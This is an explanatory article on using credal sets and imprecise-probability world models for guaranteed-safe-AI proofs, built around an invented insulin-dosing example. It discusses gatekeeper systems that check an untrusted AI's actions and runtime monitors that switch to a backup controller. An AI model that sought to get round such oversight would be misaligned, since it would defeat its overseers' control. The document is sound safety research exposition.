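# Credal sets and infra-Bayesian models for people and biological processes in AI safety guarantees

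## What is a credal-set world model, and what does it guarantee?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers try to prove that an AI system keeps the chance of harm below a stated limit, instead of relying on tests alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and described the three components that such a proof needs. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, usually an upper limit on the probability of a defined harm. The verifier is the procedure that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, where the proof is short enough for a person to read and check.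 A proved upper bound on the probability of failure belongs at Level 9.

Much of the difficulty is that a safety proof holds only relative to the world model and cannot show that the model matches the world. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for some settings, such as aircraft controllers, but a patient's metabolism and habits are harder to model. For such components, several proposals, including the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions and require the safety bound to hold for every distribution in the set.

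### Three ways to describe an uncertain component

Suppose an AI recommends daily insulin doses to a person with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the harm named in the specification is a severe episode of low blood sugar on a given day. Some days the user follows the advice and some days the user departs from it, by skipping a meal after the injection, say, or by guessing at a different dose. (Every number in this example is invented. None comes from clinical data.)

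The simplest model of the user is a single probability distribution, such as one in which the user departs from the advice with probability 0.15. This model is easy to compute with, but someone has to justify the 0.15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the general problem with a climate example. If 0.75 is the right degree of belief that mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, why not 0.75001, or 0.7497? The evidence does not pick out one figure, so a safety proof that uses one assumes more precision than the evidence supports.

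At the other extreme, the model lists the user's possible behaviours, such as following the advice or departing from it, without assigning them probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, which Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish from randomness. In their account, the world model may specify a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the safety specification against every combination of those behaviours. Nobody has to justify a probability for what the user will do, but the list can't include evidence about how likely each behaviour is, such as records showing that the user's departures are uncommon.

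A credal set lies between the two. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, each a possible description of the component. In the example, it might contain every distribution on which the user departs from the advice with probability between 0.05 and 0.3. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so distributions with a probability of exactly 0.05 or 0.3 belong to it. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. The other two descriptions are special cases. A single distribution is a credal set with one member, and a bare list corresponds to the set of all distributions over the listed behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes the present state of the world and the AI's action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next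 state, which allows all three kinds of description.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a standard example of what the set adds. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and nothing known about the urn favours one value over another. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single distribution allows both preferences to maximise expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

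The distinction behind Ellsberg's urn appears earlier in Knight (1921), *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty", now called Knightian uncertainty, for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Unlike later writers, he thought that a person facing a single isolated case would act on an estimate in the same way whether or not the uncertainty was measurable. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who coined the term "credal set", defended sets of probabilities from 1974 onwards, beginning with *On indeterminate probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view that refusing to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. The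 statistician Peter Walley developed the idea into a full theory of statistical inference in a 1991 book, and the phrase "imprecise probability" became common mostly because of him. Infra-Bayesianism later generalised the credal set to an object called an infradistribution.

In most of this literature, the set represents someone's state of belief, and its members are like the opinions of a committee. A safety proof also requires the set to contain a correct description of the component, whatever anyone believes.

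### Lower and upper values

Let K be a credal set and H the event that harm occurs. Each distribution P in K assigns some probability P(H) to the harm. The lower and upper probabilities of H are the smallest and largest of these values:

P_low(H) = min { P(H) : P in K }

P_up(H) = max { P(H) : P in K }

In the urn, the lower probability of blue is 0 and the upper probability is 2/3, while for red both are 1/3. Upper and lower probabilities are related by P_up(H) = 1 − P_low(not H), so an upper probability of harm of 2% is the same as a lower probability of safety of 98%.

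Some harms come in degrees, and for these the definitions extend to expectations. Let f be a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome ω, such as the cost of treating whatever happened. Each P in K gives f an expected value, the probability-weighted sum

E_P(f) = Σ P(ω) f(ω)

and the lower and upper expectations, E_low(f) and E_up(f), are the smallest and largest of these sums over K. If f is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, its expectation is just the probability of harm, so probabilities are a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives the pair a betting interpretation. The lower expectation of a gamble is the most that a person would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least for which the same person would sell it. In the forum post *Imprecise Probability I* the gap between upper and lower probability accordingly goes by its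 market name, the bid-ask spread.

Making a set of distributions convex, by adding every weighted average of its members, doesn't change the bounds on any single probability or expectation, because an average of two distributions gives a value between the values those two give. A list of probability intervals holds less information than the set that produced it. In the urn example, the intervals for blue and yellow don't record that more blue marbles mean fewer yellow ones. Each color has an upper probability of 2/3, and these add up to 4/3, but the probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3 under every distribution in the set.

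### The form of the guarantee

A guarantee relative to a credal-set world model has the form:

for every P in K, P(H) ≤ p

where p is the limit in the specification. This is the same as requiring P_up(H) ≤ p. The AI's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, stays fixed while P ranges over the set, so one policy has to be good enough for all the members at once. Nor do the members get a vote. If a thousand distributions put the probability of harm near zero and one puts it above p, the proof fails.

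The guarantee carries over to the real world if the component's true behaviour matches some member of K. If it doesn't, the real probability of harm might still be below p, but the proof gives no reason to think so. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, where feasible, to be a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it covers everything the real system can do and possibly more. Enlarging K can only raise the upper probability or leave it unchanged, so a bound proved for a large set also holds for every smaller set inside it. A larger K is more likely to contain the true behaviour, but the bound may be weaker.

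Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to add a margin for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a policy provably satisfies a specification over n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. But for a component that is hard to assign probabilities to, ε may be as hard to justify as the probability that the credal set was supposed to avoid. The margin can also exceed the limit on harm. With ε = 0.05, the allowance for model error over a single step is already larger than a 2% limit.

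A broader worry is that the world may be too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. A regulator can dispute an explicit assumption, or a monitor can check it while the system runs, though it can still be false.

### One day of insulin advice

The insulin example needs three probabilities, and each has a range:

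- On a day when the user follows the advice, a severe episode has probability f, between 0.001 and 0.004.
- On a day when the user departs from it, a severe episode has probability g, between 0.002 and 0.05.
- The user departs from the advice with probability d, between 0.05 and 0.3.

Any combination of values within these ranges counts as possible. The resulting distributions over the four outcomes (followed or departed, with or without an episode) form a credal set, because each range amounts to a pair of linear inequalities. For instance, the probability of "departed and had an episode" must be between 0.002 and 0.05 times the probability of "departed".

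Every day is either a day of following or a day of departing, so the probability of harm on a given day is

P(H) = (1 − d) × f + d × g

For the upper bound, notice that raising f or g raises P(H) whatever d is. So set f = 0.004 and g = 0.05. Departing is now the more dangerous course, and the worst case has as much of it as the set permits, d = 0.3:

P_up(H) = 0.7 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0028 + 0.015 = 0.0178

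For the lower bound, set f = 0.001 and g = 0.002. Departing is still the more dangerous course, by a little, so the best case has as little of it as possible, d = 0.05:

P_low(H) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.00095 + 0.0001 = 0.00105

The ranges for f and g overlap, so the set also contains distributions under which departing is safer than following (for example, f = 0.004 and g = 0.002). Under these distributions, a more disobedient user is safer. They don't affect either bound, but they show why the extremes of d have to be calculated rather than chosen by assuming that disobedience is bad.

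The daily probability of a severe episode thus lies between 0.00105 and 0.0178. If the specification limits this probability to 0.02, the AI meets it even under the worst distribution in the set. That limit would be very lax as a medical standard, because a user at the limit could expect about seven severe episodes a year. If the limit is 0.0001, the AI fails, because even the most favourable distribution in the set gives a probability more than ten times the limit.

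Whether the 2% limit is met depends on where the ranges end. Suppose the user in fact departs from the advice on 40% of days, with f and g at their upper ends. The probability of harm is then 0.6 × 0.004 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0224, which exceeds the limit. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption that d is at most 0.3 would be false, and inspecting the proof could not reveal this.

### Vacuous bounds and uninformative bounds

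People who complain that worst-case bounds are "too wide" may have either of two faults in mind. A vacuous bound excludes nothing, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1. A bound can also exclude a great deal and still be uninformative for a decision, because it cannot separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones at the required threshold. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the bound alone. Whether it is uninformative for a decision depends on the limit as well. Loosening the insulin model step by step produces both faults:

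| Model of the user and the body | Lower | Upper | Against a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution (f = 0.002, g = 0.02, d = 0.15) | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | Meets it |
| The credal set above | 0.00105 | 0.0178 | Meets it |
| Same f and g; nothing known about d | 0.001 | 0.05 | Undecided |
| Same f and d; nothing known about g | 0.0007 | 0.3028 | Undecided |
| Same f; nothing known about d or g | 0 | 1 | Undecided (vacuous) |

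The third row lists the user's possible choices without assigning them probabilities. Its bound still rules out any probability of harm above 5%, but the worst case is now a user who departs from the advice every day. The 2% limit falls inside the interval, so the bound can't show that the limit is met. The rough knowledge that departures happen on at most 30% of days lowers the upper figure from 0.05 to 0.0178, which is below the limit. The credal set is therefore more useful than plain nondeterminism in this example. Only the last row is vacuous, and it assumes no knowledge of either the user's choice or its consequences.

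The credal set looks less useful than the single distribution when the limit is 0.5% a day. The single distribution gives 0.0047, so the AI passes. The credal set gives an interval with 0.005 well inside it, so the verifier can neither certify the AI nor show that it breaks the limit. This result can fairly be read either as accurately reflecting ignorance or as showing that the credal set is useless at that threshold. Better evidence could settle the question. If it lowered the upper end of g from 0.05 to about 0.0073 and the other ranges stayed the same, the worst case would fall to 0.005 and the AI would pass. Under the limit of 1 in 10,000, where the AI fails outright, no narrowing of the ranges can help, and the developers would have to change the AI itself or the way people use it.

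## Why were sets of models proposed for people and living systems?

The proposal comes mainly from two 2024 documents, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple is the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and wrote *Safeguarded AI* as the founding thesis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK. He was also the programme's first director.

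In the thesis, Dalrymple describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and lets it act only within agreed limits. An untrusted AI can do the hard work of finding a proof, because a simple program can check the finished proof. No such program can check the world model against reality, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it, which means they have to be able to read it.

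### Accurate models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a sufficiently accurate model of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem entirely by hand. Researchers could instead learn the model from data, but many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, and a large learned model may be no easier to understand than the AI whose safety is in question.

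For people, Dalrymple and colleagues add a more basic objection. A model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and interpretable would itself be an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do roughly whatever people can. They state this in a parenthesis without arguing for it, but the reasoning is simple. If a program can accurately predict what a mathematician will write when asked for a proof, it can produce the proof. The same is true of legal advice, computer code and anything else that people produce by thinking. Developers would therefore need to build a general AI, and understand how it works, before they could certify one.

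To avoid this problem, they propose keeping the model readable and replacing precise prediction with nondeterminism, so that each person is represented by a class of possible behaviours. Each behaviour can itself be random. For the insulin user, one might be "departs from the advice on 5% of days" and another "departs on 30% of days". Averaging doesn't change the bounds, so the class gives the same bound as the credal set it generates.

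Such a class is easy to audit. A diabetes nurse could read it and object that some patients ignore the advice far more often than it allows. Verifying it is harder, because each additional person multiplies the number of possible combinations of behaviour. Ten people with four possible behaviours each have 4^10 combinations, just over a million, so a verifier would need a way to reason about many of them at once.

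The argument from general intelligence counts only against an accurate, readable model of everything that a person might do. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that a world model needn't be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification. The insulin model needs to include only how often the user departs from the advice and what happens then, which can be estimated without a general AI. A set is still useful there because the records may not determine a single number. The argument is strongest when an AI talks freely with people, since almost anything they say or do might then matter to safety. But the class of possible behaviours is then also very hard to write down.

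### Missing facts about cells

Dalrymple and colleagues extend the same treatment to "other highly complex systems" in a single sentence, and they discuss biology mainly in a footnote. The footnote is part of their description of Level 4, the most ambitious kind of world model, which comes with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics. They rate world models from Level 0, where assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data, to Level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world and no model is necessary.

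Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. The laws of physics determine how a cell of a given make-up responds to the molecule, but not which proteins the cell contains, because that depends on evolution and on one person's genes and history. Somebody has to infer such facts from observations. Dalrymple and colleagues want that inference to be cautious and to allow for both Bayesian uncertainty, which probabilities express, and Knightian uncertainty.

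The footnote on cells concerns missing data, and laboratories can collect more. For people, the reason given is that a full model of a person would be too complicated to audit. Cells are complicated too, so that reason may also apply to them.

Critics had objected that proofs about the physical world would need detailed and complete data on its initial conditions. Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme under Dalrymple and later became its director, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that only a deterministic model needs such data. Her example is a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50. This can be true even if nobody has measured everything that affects the temperature. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A safety proof needs a sound model, but the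 model need not be complete.

For toxicity, a sound model could class harmless molecules as possibly toxic, but it could never class a toxic one as safe. Ammann accepts this kind of error in her proposal for screening viruses, which would also reject some helpful gene therapies. However, soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a model that classed every molecule as possibly toxic would be sound but useless to anyone developing drugs.

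### Mixing levels of rigour

A system that involves people and cells also has parts that engineers understand well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one system can mix levels of rigour, with perhaps Level 5 for its sensors and a much weaker level for its interactions with society. In the insulin example, developers might prove that the dose calculator never outputs a dose above a fixed maximum, whatever its input, while describing the patient's body and habits with ranges of probabilities.

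Rigorous analysis of the well-understood parts of a system has limited benefit when most of the risk comes from the less understood parts. In the insulin calculation, the worst-case probability of harm was 0.0178 a day. Of that, 0.015 came from days when the user didn't follow the advice, and even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce it.

Modellers can also simplify a difficult part instead of describing it in full. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest to model, and the simulation represented it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the springs came with no certified limit on their error, which matters more for a safety proof than for table tennis, where a robot can misjudge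 some shots and still win.

As a safeguard, she suggests a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to a more cautious backup controller when the two don't match. This works best when errors show up quickly. In the earlier example, the insulin model allows departures on at most 30% of days, but the user departs on 40%. Over sixty days, the user would depart 24 times on average, compared with 18 at the 30% rate. The difference is less than two standard deviations, so after two months the monitor might still be unable to distinguish it from chance, and the user would have been running a higher risk than the proof allowed.

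### One framework for two kinds of uncertainty

The guarantee Dalrymple wants from the programme already combines probability with nondeterminism, because the limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome must hold for every plausible set of initial conditions in the environment where the AI will operate. He contrasts this with ordinary testing, where evaluators try a finite list of prompts and learn little about any others.

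He also wants models from different fields to fit together. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for instance, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. A grid operator may have good statistics for demand under given conditions but no sensible probability for whether a government will order a lockdown. If one modelling language handled only probabilities and another only lists of possibilities, joining the two models would require inventing a probability or throwing the statistics away. Dalrymple therefore asks for a single mathematical framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. He names three candidates, all built from convex sets of distributions, including one from infra-Bayesianism.

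An appendix to the thesis, under the heading "Epistemic conservatism", explains why probability alone won't do. Probability is more cautious than determinism, and nondeterminism is a second kind of caution. Dalrymple argues that modellers can't do without it, because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability distribution, and not even with a natural measure of size that would define a uniform one. (He adds a third kind, "partiality", for processes that may never finish, such as a program that hangs.)

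The probability of an event can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose doctors know only that a patient's body takes between one and three hours to remove half of a drug. If they spread probability evenly over these times, the chance that it takes more than two hours is 1/2. But they could also describe the patient by the rate of removal, which is inversely proportional to the time and so runs from 1/3 to 1 in suitable units. Times above two hours correspond to rates between 1/3 and 1/2, which is a quarter of the range, so spreading probability evenly over the rates gives a chance of 1/4. Both descriptions are natural, and the doctors have no reason to prefer either. A credal set containing every distribution between one and three hours avoids the choice, but it leaves the chance anywhere from 0 to 1. For a space such as "everything a user might type", it isn't clear what spreading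 probability evenly would mean.

Dalrymple meets the same difficulty in another appendix, where a rough model of international competition needs the probability that mainstream AI development ends in an accident. He chooses 50% because, among all distributions over the two outcomes, the even one has the smallest maximum distance from the rest, where distance measures how much probability must move and how far. He rejects the simpler argument that there are two outcomes and no reason to prefer either, since nothing makes them interchangeable. His method may be a reasonable way to pick one number for a rough strategic model, but it would not be enough for a safety proof, because a limit that holds for the distribution at the centre of a set can fail for those at its edges.

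The thesis also gives a sample specification, under which the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The insulin specification, by contrast, counted every severe episode, whatever its cause. The sample specification makes the human component harder to model because the world model has to describe both how the user behaves with the AI's advice and how the same user would have behaved without it, and no record can contain both for the same day.

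The verifier's job is to find the worst case in such a model. One option in Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) is to train AI systems to search for the least favourable way of settling whatever the model leaves open. He places this at Level 7 on the scale for verifiers, two levels below a proved upper bound. The search improves with more computation, but at any point it may have missed the most harmful behaviour.

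### Which problems the programme chose

The programme didn't plan to begin with poorly understood problems, even though sets of distributions can in principle represent very poor knowledge. Dalrymple's criteria for early demonstrations required the field to be "known in principle", which excluded problems where scientists lack a solid shared understanding or can't measure the phenomenon in enough detail. The field also had to be "predictable in principle", which excluded systems that small differences in starting conditions can send in very different directions. Ideally, the problem would be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts".

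His list of candidate fields nevertheless included infectious disease, clinical trials, medical devices and robots that work around people, alongside power grids, telecommunications and supply chains. Some of these satisfy the criteria more easily than others. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a team that chose pharmaceutical supply chains, with the aim of delivering more drugs on time. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. Such a model has to cover warehouses and orders but can leave out what the drugs do in the body.

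Ammann is more explicit about people. She thinks guaranteed safe AI is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, in ways that don't average out across a large group. It suits fields with a solid scientific basis where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, and her examples of a good fit are grids, supply chains and research planning. She also thinks it is unpromising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

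The law of large numbers removes randomness from an average, but not uncertainty about the underlying probabilities. If a million people each do something independently with probability exactly 0.15, the share who do it will almost certainly fall between 14.9% and 15.1%. But if each person's probability is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.3, the share could be almost anywhere from 5% to 30%, however many people there are. Grid operators are in a better position because their records of total demand constrain the average directly.

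The insulin example is a poor fit by Ammann's standard because the harm depends on what one user does on one day. A regulator could improve the fit by limiting the number of severe episodes among all users in a year, since records from the whole population would then apply. But a limit on the total would allow a few patients to face a much higher risk if the rest were safe enough.

Ammann's restriction is in some tension with the original case for nondeterminism, which was mainly about people, but the two are compatible if we separate soundness from usefulness. A wide enough set gives a sound model of any individual. Ammann presumably made the restriction because a guarantee over such a set would be of little use.

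Dalrymple and colleagues were less worried that the world is too chaotic to model. They noted that many of the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, it should be predictable enough for a good world model. I put less weight on this argument than they do if people must be able to audit the model, because a capable AI's knowledge might be impossible for people to read.

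A plan can also succeed through constant correction and little prediction, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

### The change of course in 2025

The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help build the models and find the proofs, and applications. ARIA meant to give the machine-learning work to a single institution. It dropped that part in November 2025, and Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would be developed without its help. He thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants.

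Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, dated May 2026, describes the new plan. ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, and moved it to the tools. Ammann's second reason for the change is that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI and is due to end in late 2027.

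Applications start with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in the interview was a firewall with a formal proof of correctness, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has already produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software is also much easier to prove things about than a patient, because its code completely describes what it is meant to do on the machine, and many useful proofs about it need no model of human behaviour.

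Imprecise models remain a research aim. Ammann again calls for a framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she lists moving from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic" models as one way to widen what formal methods can handle. Her possible applications include medical-device controllers, robots around people, epidemiology and clinical trials. The programme intends to move towards richer systems of this kind as its tools mature.

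Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, including those of epidemics and ecosystems, may have to shift from checking correctness to checking consistency. Suppose one part of an epidemic model assumes that a lockdown halves people's contacts, and another calculates hospital admissions as if contacts had stayed the same. A consistency check could catch the contradiction, but it could not show whether lockdowns really halve contacts, and a model that passed could still be wrong about how many people will fall ill. Such a check would help scientists and officials who use the model to inform a decision, but it would not give them an upper limit on the probability of harm.

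## How is a credal set built for a component nobody can specify?

The insulin example took its ranges as given, but in practice somebody has to choose them. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) reports "no consensus" on how to construct credal sets in a principled way that also works for large models. The methods in use differ in what the modeller must already know and which possibilities they leave out.

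Many of the formulas come from operations research, where people call the set of distributions an "ambiguity set" and look for the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, point out that this worst-case expected loss is the same as an upper expectation in the theory of credal sets, so results carry over between the two fields.

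### Intervals and lists of behaviours

The most direct method is to ask experts for a lowest and a highest probability for each outcome. The credal set then contains every distribution that respects all of these limits. If H covers several outcomes, its upper probability is the smaller of two numbers:

P_up(H) = min { sum of the upper limits inside H, 1 − sum of the lower limits outside H }

The harmful outcomes can't exceed their own upper limits, and they have to leave room for the lower limits of everything else.

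As with Ellsberg's urn, intervals leave out how the probabilities of the outcomes are related. Suppose experts have two kinds of patient in mind. One follows the advice on 80% of days and skips a meal on 20%. The other follows it on 60%, injects late on 20% and guesses the dose on 20%. Each kind of patient skips a meal or guesses the dose on 20% of days. But if the experts report only an interval for each outcome, the set also contains a patient they didn't have in mind, who follows the advice on 60% of days, skips a meal on 20% and guesses the dose on 20%. Including this patient raises the upper probability of "skips or guesses" from 20% to 40%.

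The class of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed avoids this, because the modellers list complete distributions, P_1 to P_M. As *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes, the upper probability is the largest value on the list:

P_up(H) = max { P_1(H), ..., P_M(H) }

The set built from intervals contains the set built from the list, so it is sound whenever the list is. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states that the two sets are equal when there are only two outcomes. Both methods fail in the same way if the experts forget a kind of patient or give intervals that are too narrow.

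### Limits and averages

If modellers know only which outcomes are possible, the credal set contains every probability distribution over those outcomes, and the upper expectation of a loss is the largest possible loss.

Known averages narrow the credal set to the distributions that match them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) treats two classical inequalities as worst cases over such sets. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has mean μ reaches a threshold τ with probability at most μ/τ. A patient who averages 0.2 severe episodes a year therefore has at most a 20% chance of having any in a given year. If the standard deviation is also known, then by Chebyshev's inequality the quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k².

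These bounds need very little information, but they are far too weak for strict limits. The bound 1/k² falls to 1 in 10,000 only if the harmful values lie at least 100 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a patient's blood sugar has mean 8 mmol/L and standard deviation 2, and harm begins below 3. That threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the bound on the probability of harm is 0.16. A lower threshold wouldn't help much. Blood sugar can't fall below zero, which is 4 standard deviations below the mean, and the bound there is still 0.0625.

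The inequality can't be improved from the mean and standard deviation alone, because Kuhn and colleagues give a distribution that reaches it. That distribution puts most of the probability on the mean and the rest on two points, one on each side, k standard deviations away. No patient's blood sugar looks like that, but the mean and standard deviation don't rule it out. If doctors could also assume a normal distribution, the 0.16 would drop to about 0.012.

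### A reference model with a margin for error

Modellers often have a single distribution, P0, that they only partly trust, such as one fitted to last year's records. They can build a credal set by adding a margin around P0.

The simplest margin is the contamination set, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. A share 1 − ε of the probability follows P0, and the remaining share ε may follow any distribution at all. The worst case puts the whole of that share on harm:

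P_up(H) = (1 − ε) × P0(H) + ε

For a cost f, the upper expectation is (1 − ε) times the expected cost under P0, plus ε times the largest possible cost.

If the reference probability of harm is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the upper probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099, about eleven times the reference figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on the AI. Even if the developers improved the system until the probability of harm under P0 was zero, the upper probability would still be 0.01. Whenever ε is above 0.0001, the upper probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification.

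Chen and colleagues mention that ε is commonly read as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. On this reading, the developers would have to be at least 99.99% sure of their model before they could certify anything at that limit. Few, if any, models of a person seem to deserve that much confidence.

The floor is lower if the arbitrary share applies to the user's behaviour rather than to the harm. In the insulin example, a severe episode has probability at most 0.05 even on a day when the user departs from the advice. If the user behaves arbitrarily with probability 0.01, the upper probability of harm is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0015. The floor is 0.05 × ε, so an ε of up to 0.002 could in principle meet the strict limit. This lower floor depends on the extra assumption that no user behaviour raises the probability of a severe episode above 0.05.

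Costs without an upper limit cause a different problem, because they make the upper expectation infinite for any ε above zero. Chen and colleagues use data to find a bounded region that holds most of the probability. They allow arbitrary contamination only inside that region, and control what lies outside it with a separate assumption about the tail. Certifying the region to a strict limit takes a lot of data. Their formula requires about 184 million records to show with 95% confidence that the region holds at least 99.99% of the probability.

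The other common margin is a ball, which contains every distribution within distance r of P0. There are several ways to measure the distance.

**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The upper probability is P0(H) + r, or 1 if that is smaller. It can never be below r, so it has the same kind of floor as contamination.

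**Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares the probabilities by their ratio. For a single event with reference probability p, the upper probability is the largest q that satisfies

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) proves that the upper probability q goes to zero as the reference probability p does, so q has no strict floor. But q falls extremely slowly, and is roughly r divided by log(1/p) when p is tiny. With a radius of r = 0.01, p = 0.001 gives a q of about 0.0082, and p = 10^−6 gives about 0.0016. Getting q down to 10^−4 at this radius would require p to be around 10^−48.

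**Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Modellers must therefore define a distance between any two outcomes. If every safe outcome is at least δ from every harmful one, a radius of r limits the probability that can move from safe to harmful outcomes to r/δ, so the upper probability of harm is at most P0(H) + r/δ. This suits blood sugar, where a reading of 4 is plainly closer to danger than a reading of 9, but it suits human behaviour less well, because nobody knows how far skipping a meal is from doubling a dose.

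Every row of the table sets ε or the radius to 0.01. The last column covers the case where the reference model omits the harm entirely. The Wasserstein rows assume that every safe outcome lies exactly the stated distance from harm.

| Set around the reference model | Upper probability if P0(H) = 0.001 | Upper probability if P0(H) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.01099 | 0.01 |
| Total variation | 0.011 | 0.01 |
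| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0082 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler, reversed | 0.0135 | 0.00995 |
| Wasserstein, distance 1 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein, distance 5 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The figures don't show which set is more cautious in general, because a radius of 0.01 means something different in each row. For an event with reference probability 0.5, the total variation ball allows probabilities up to 0.51 and the Kullback-Leibler ball up to about 0.57. With a reference of 0.001, none of the sets meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, because the reference is already ten times too high.

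### Failures that the reference model left out

The zero in the last column matters a great deal for safety. Suppose the model of the insulin user lists following the advice, skipping a meal and guessing a dose, but nobody thinks of a relative giving a second injection without knowing about the first. The reference probability p of a second injection is then zero, so any positive q makes the term q log(q/p) in the Kullback-Leibler formula infinite. That exceeds every radius, so making the ball bigger doesn't bring in the second injection. Kuhn and colleagues state the general result that every distribution in the ball gives probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the reference.

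A developer could thus prove a bound for a very large Kullback-Leibler ball without covering the second injection. Contamination and total variation sets cover it, and so do Wasserstein balls if the double dose is among the outcomes the modellers measured distances for. Reversing the two distributions in the Kullback-Leibler formula also works, and gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood ambiguity set. With a finite list of outcomes, this set contains the distributions under which the observed data would be likely enough, and some of them can give positive probability to a failure that hasn't happened yet.

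*A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) recommends looking for zeros in a probability model, including implicit ones, and moving some probability onto them. In the insulin model, this could mean adding an outcome called "anything else", which the verifier treats as harmful. The exact reference probability given to this outcome hardly matters. At a radius of 0.01, a reference probability of 1 in a million leads to an upper probability of 0.0016, and 1 in a billion leads to 0.0008. Adding the outcome makes the Kullback-Leibler ball safer to use, but the bound then depends almost entirely on the choice of radius.

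### Sets derived from data

Statisticians would prefer the data to determine the size of the set. One way is relative likelihood. A distribution counts as plausible if it makes the observed data at least α times as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. Suppose the user departed from the advice on 15 of 100 days, and that the days are independent. With α = 0.15, the plausible probabilities of departing run from about 0.09 to 0.23. With α = 0.01, they run from about 0.06 to 0.28. The records are the same in both cases, so the modeller's choice of α still affects the width. (How quickly more records narrow such a range is a separate question.)

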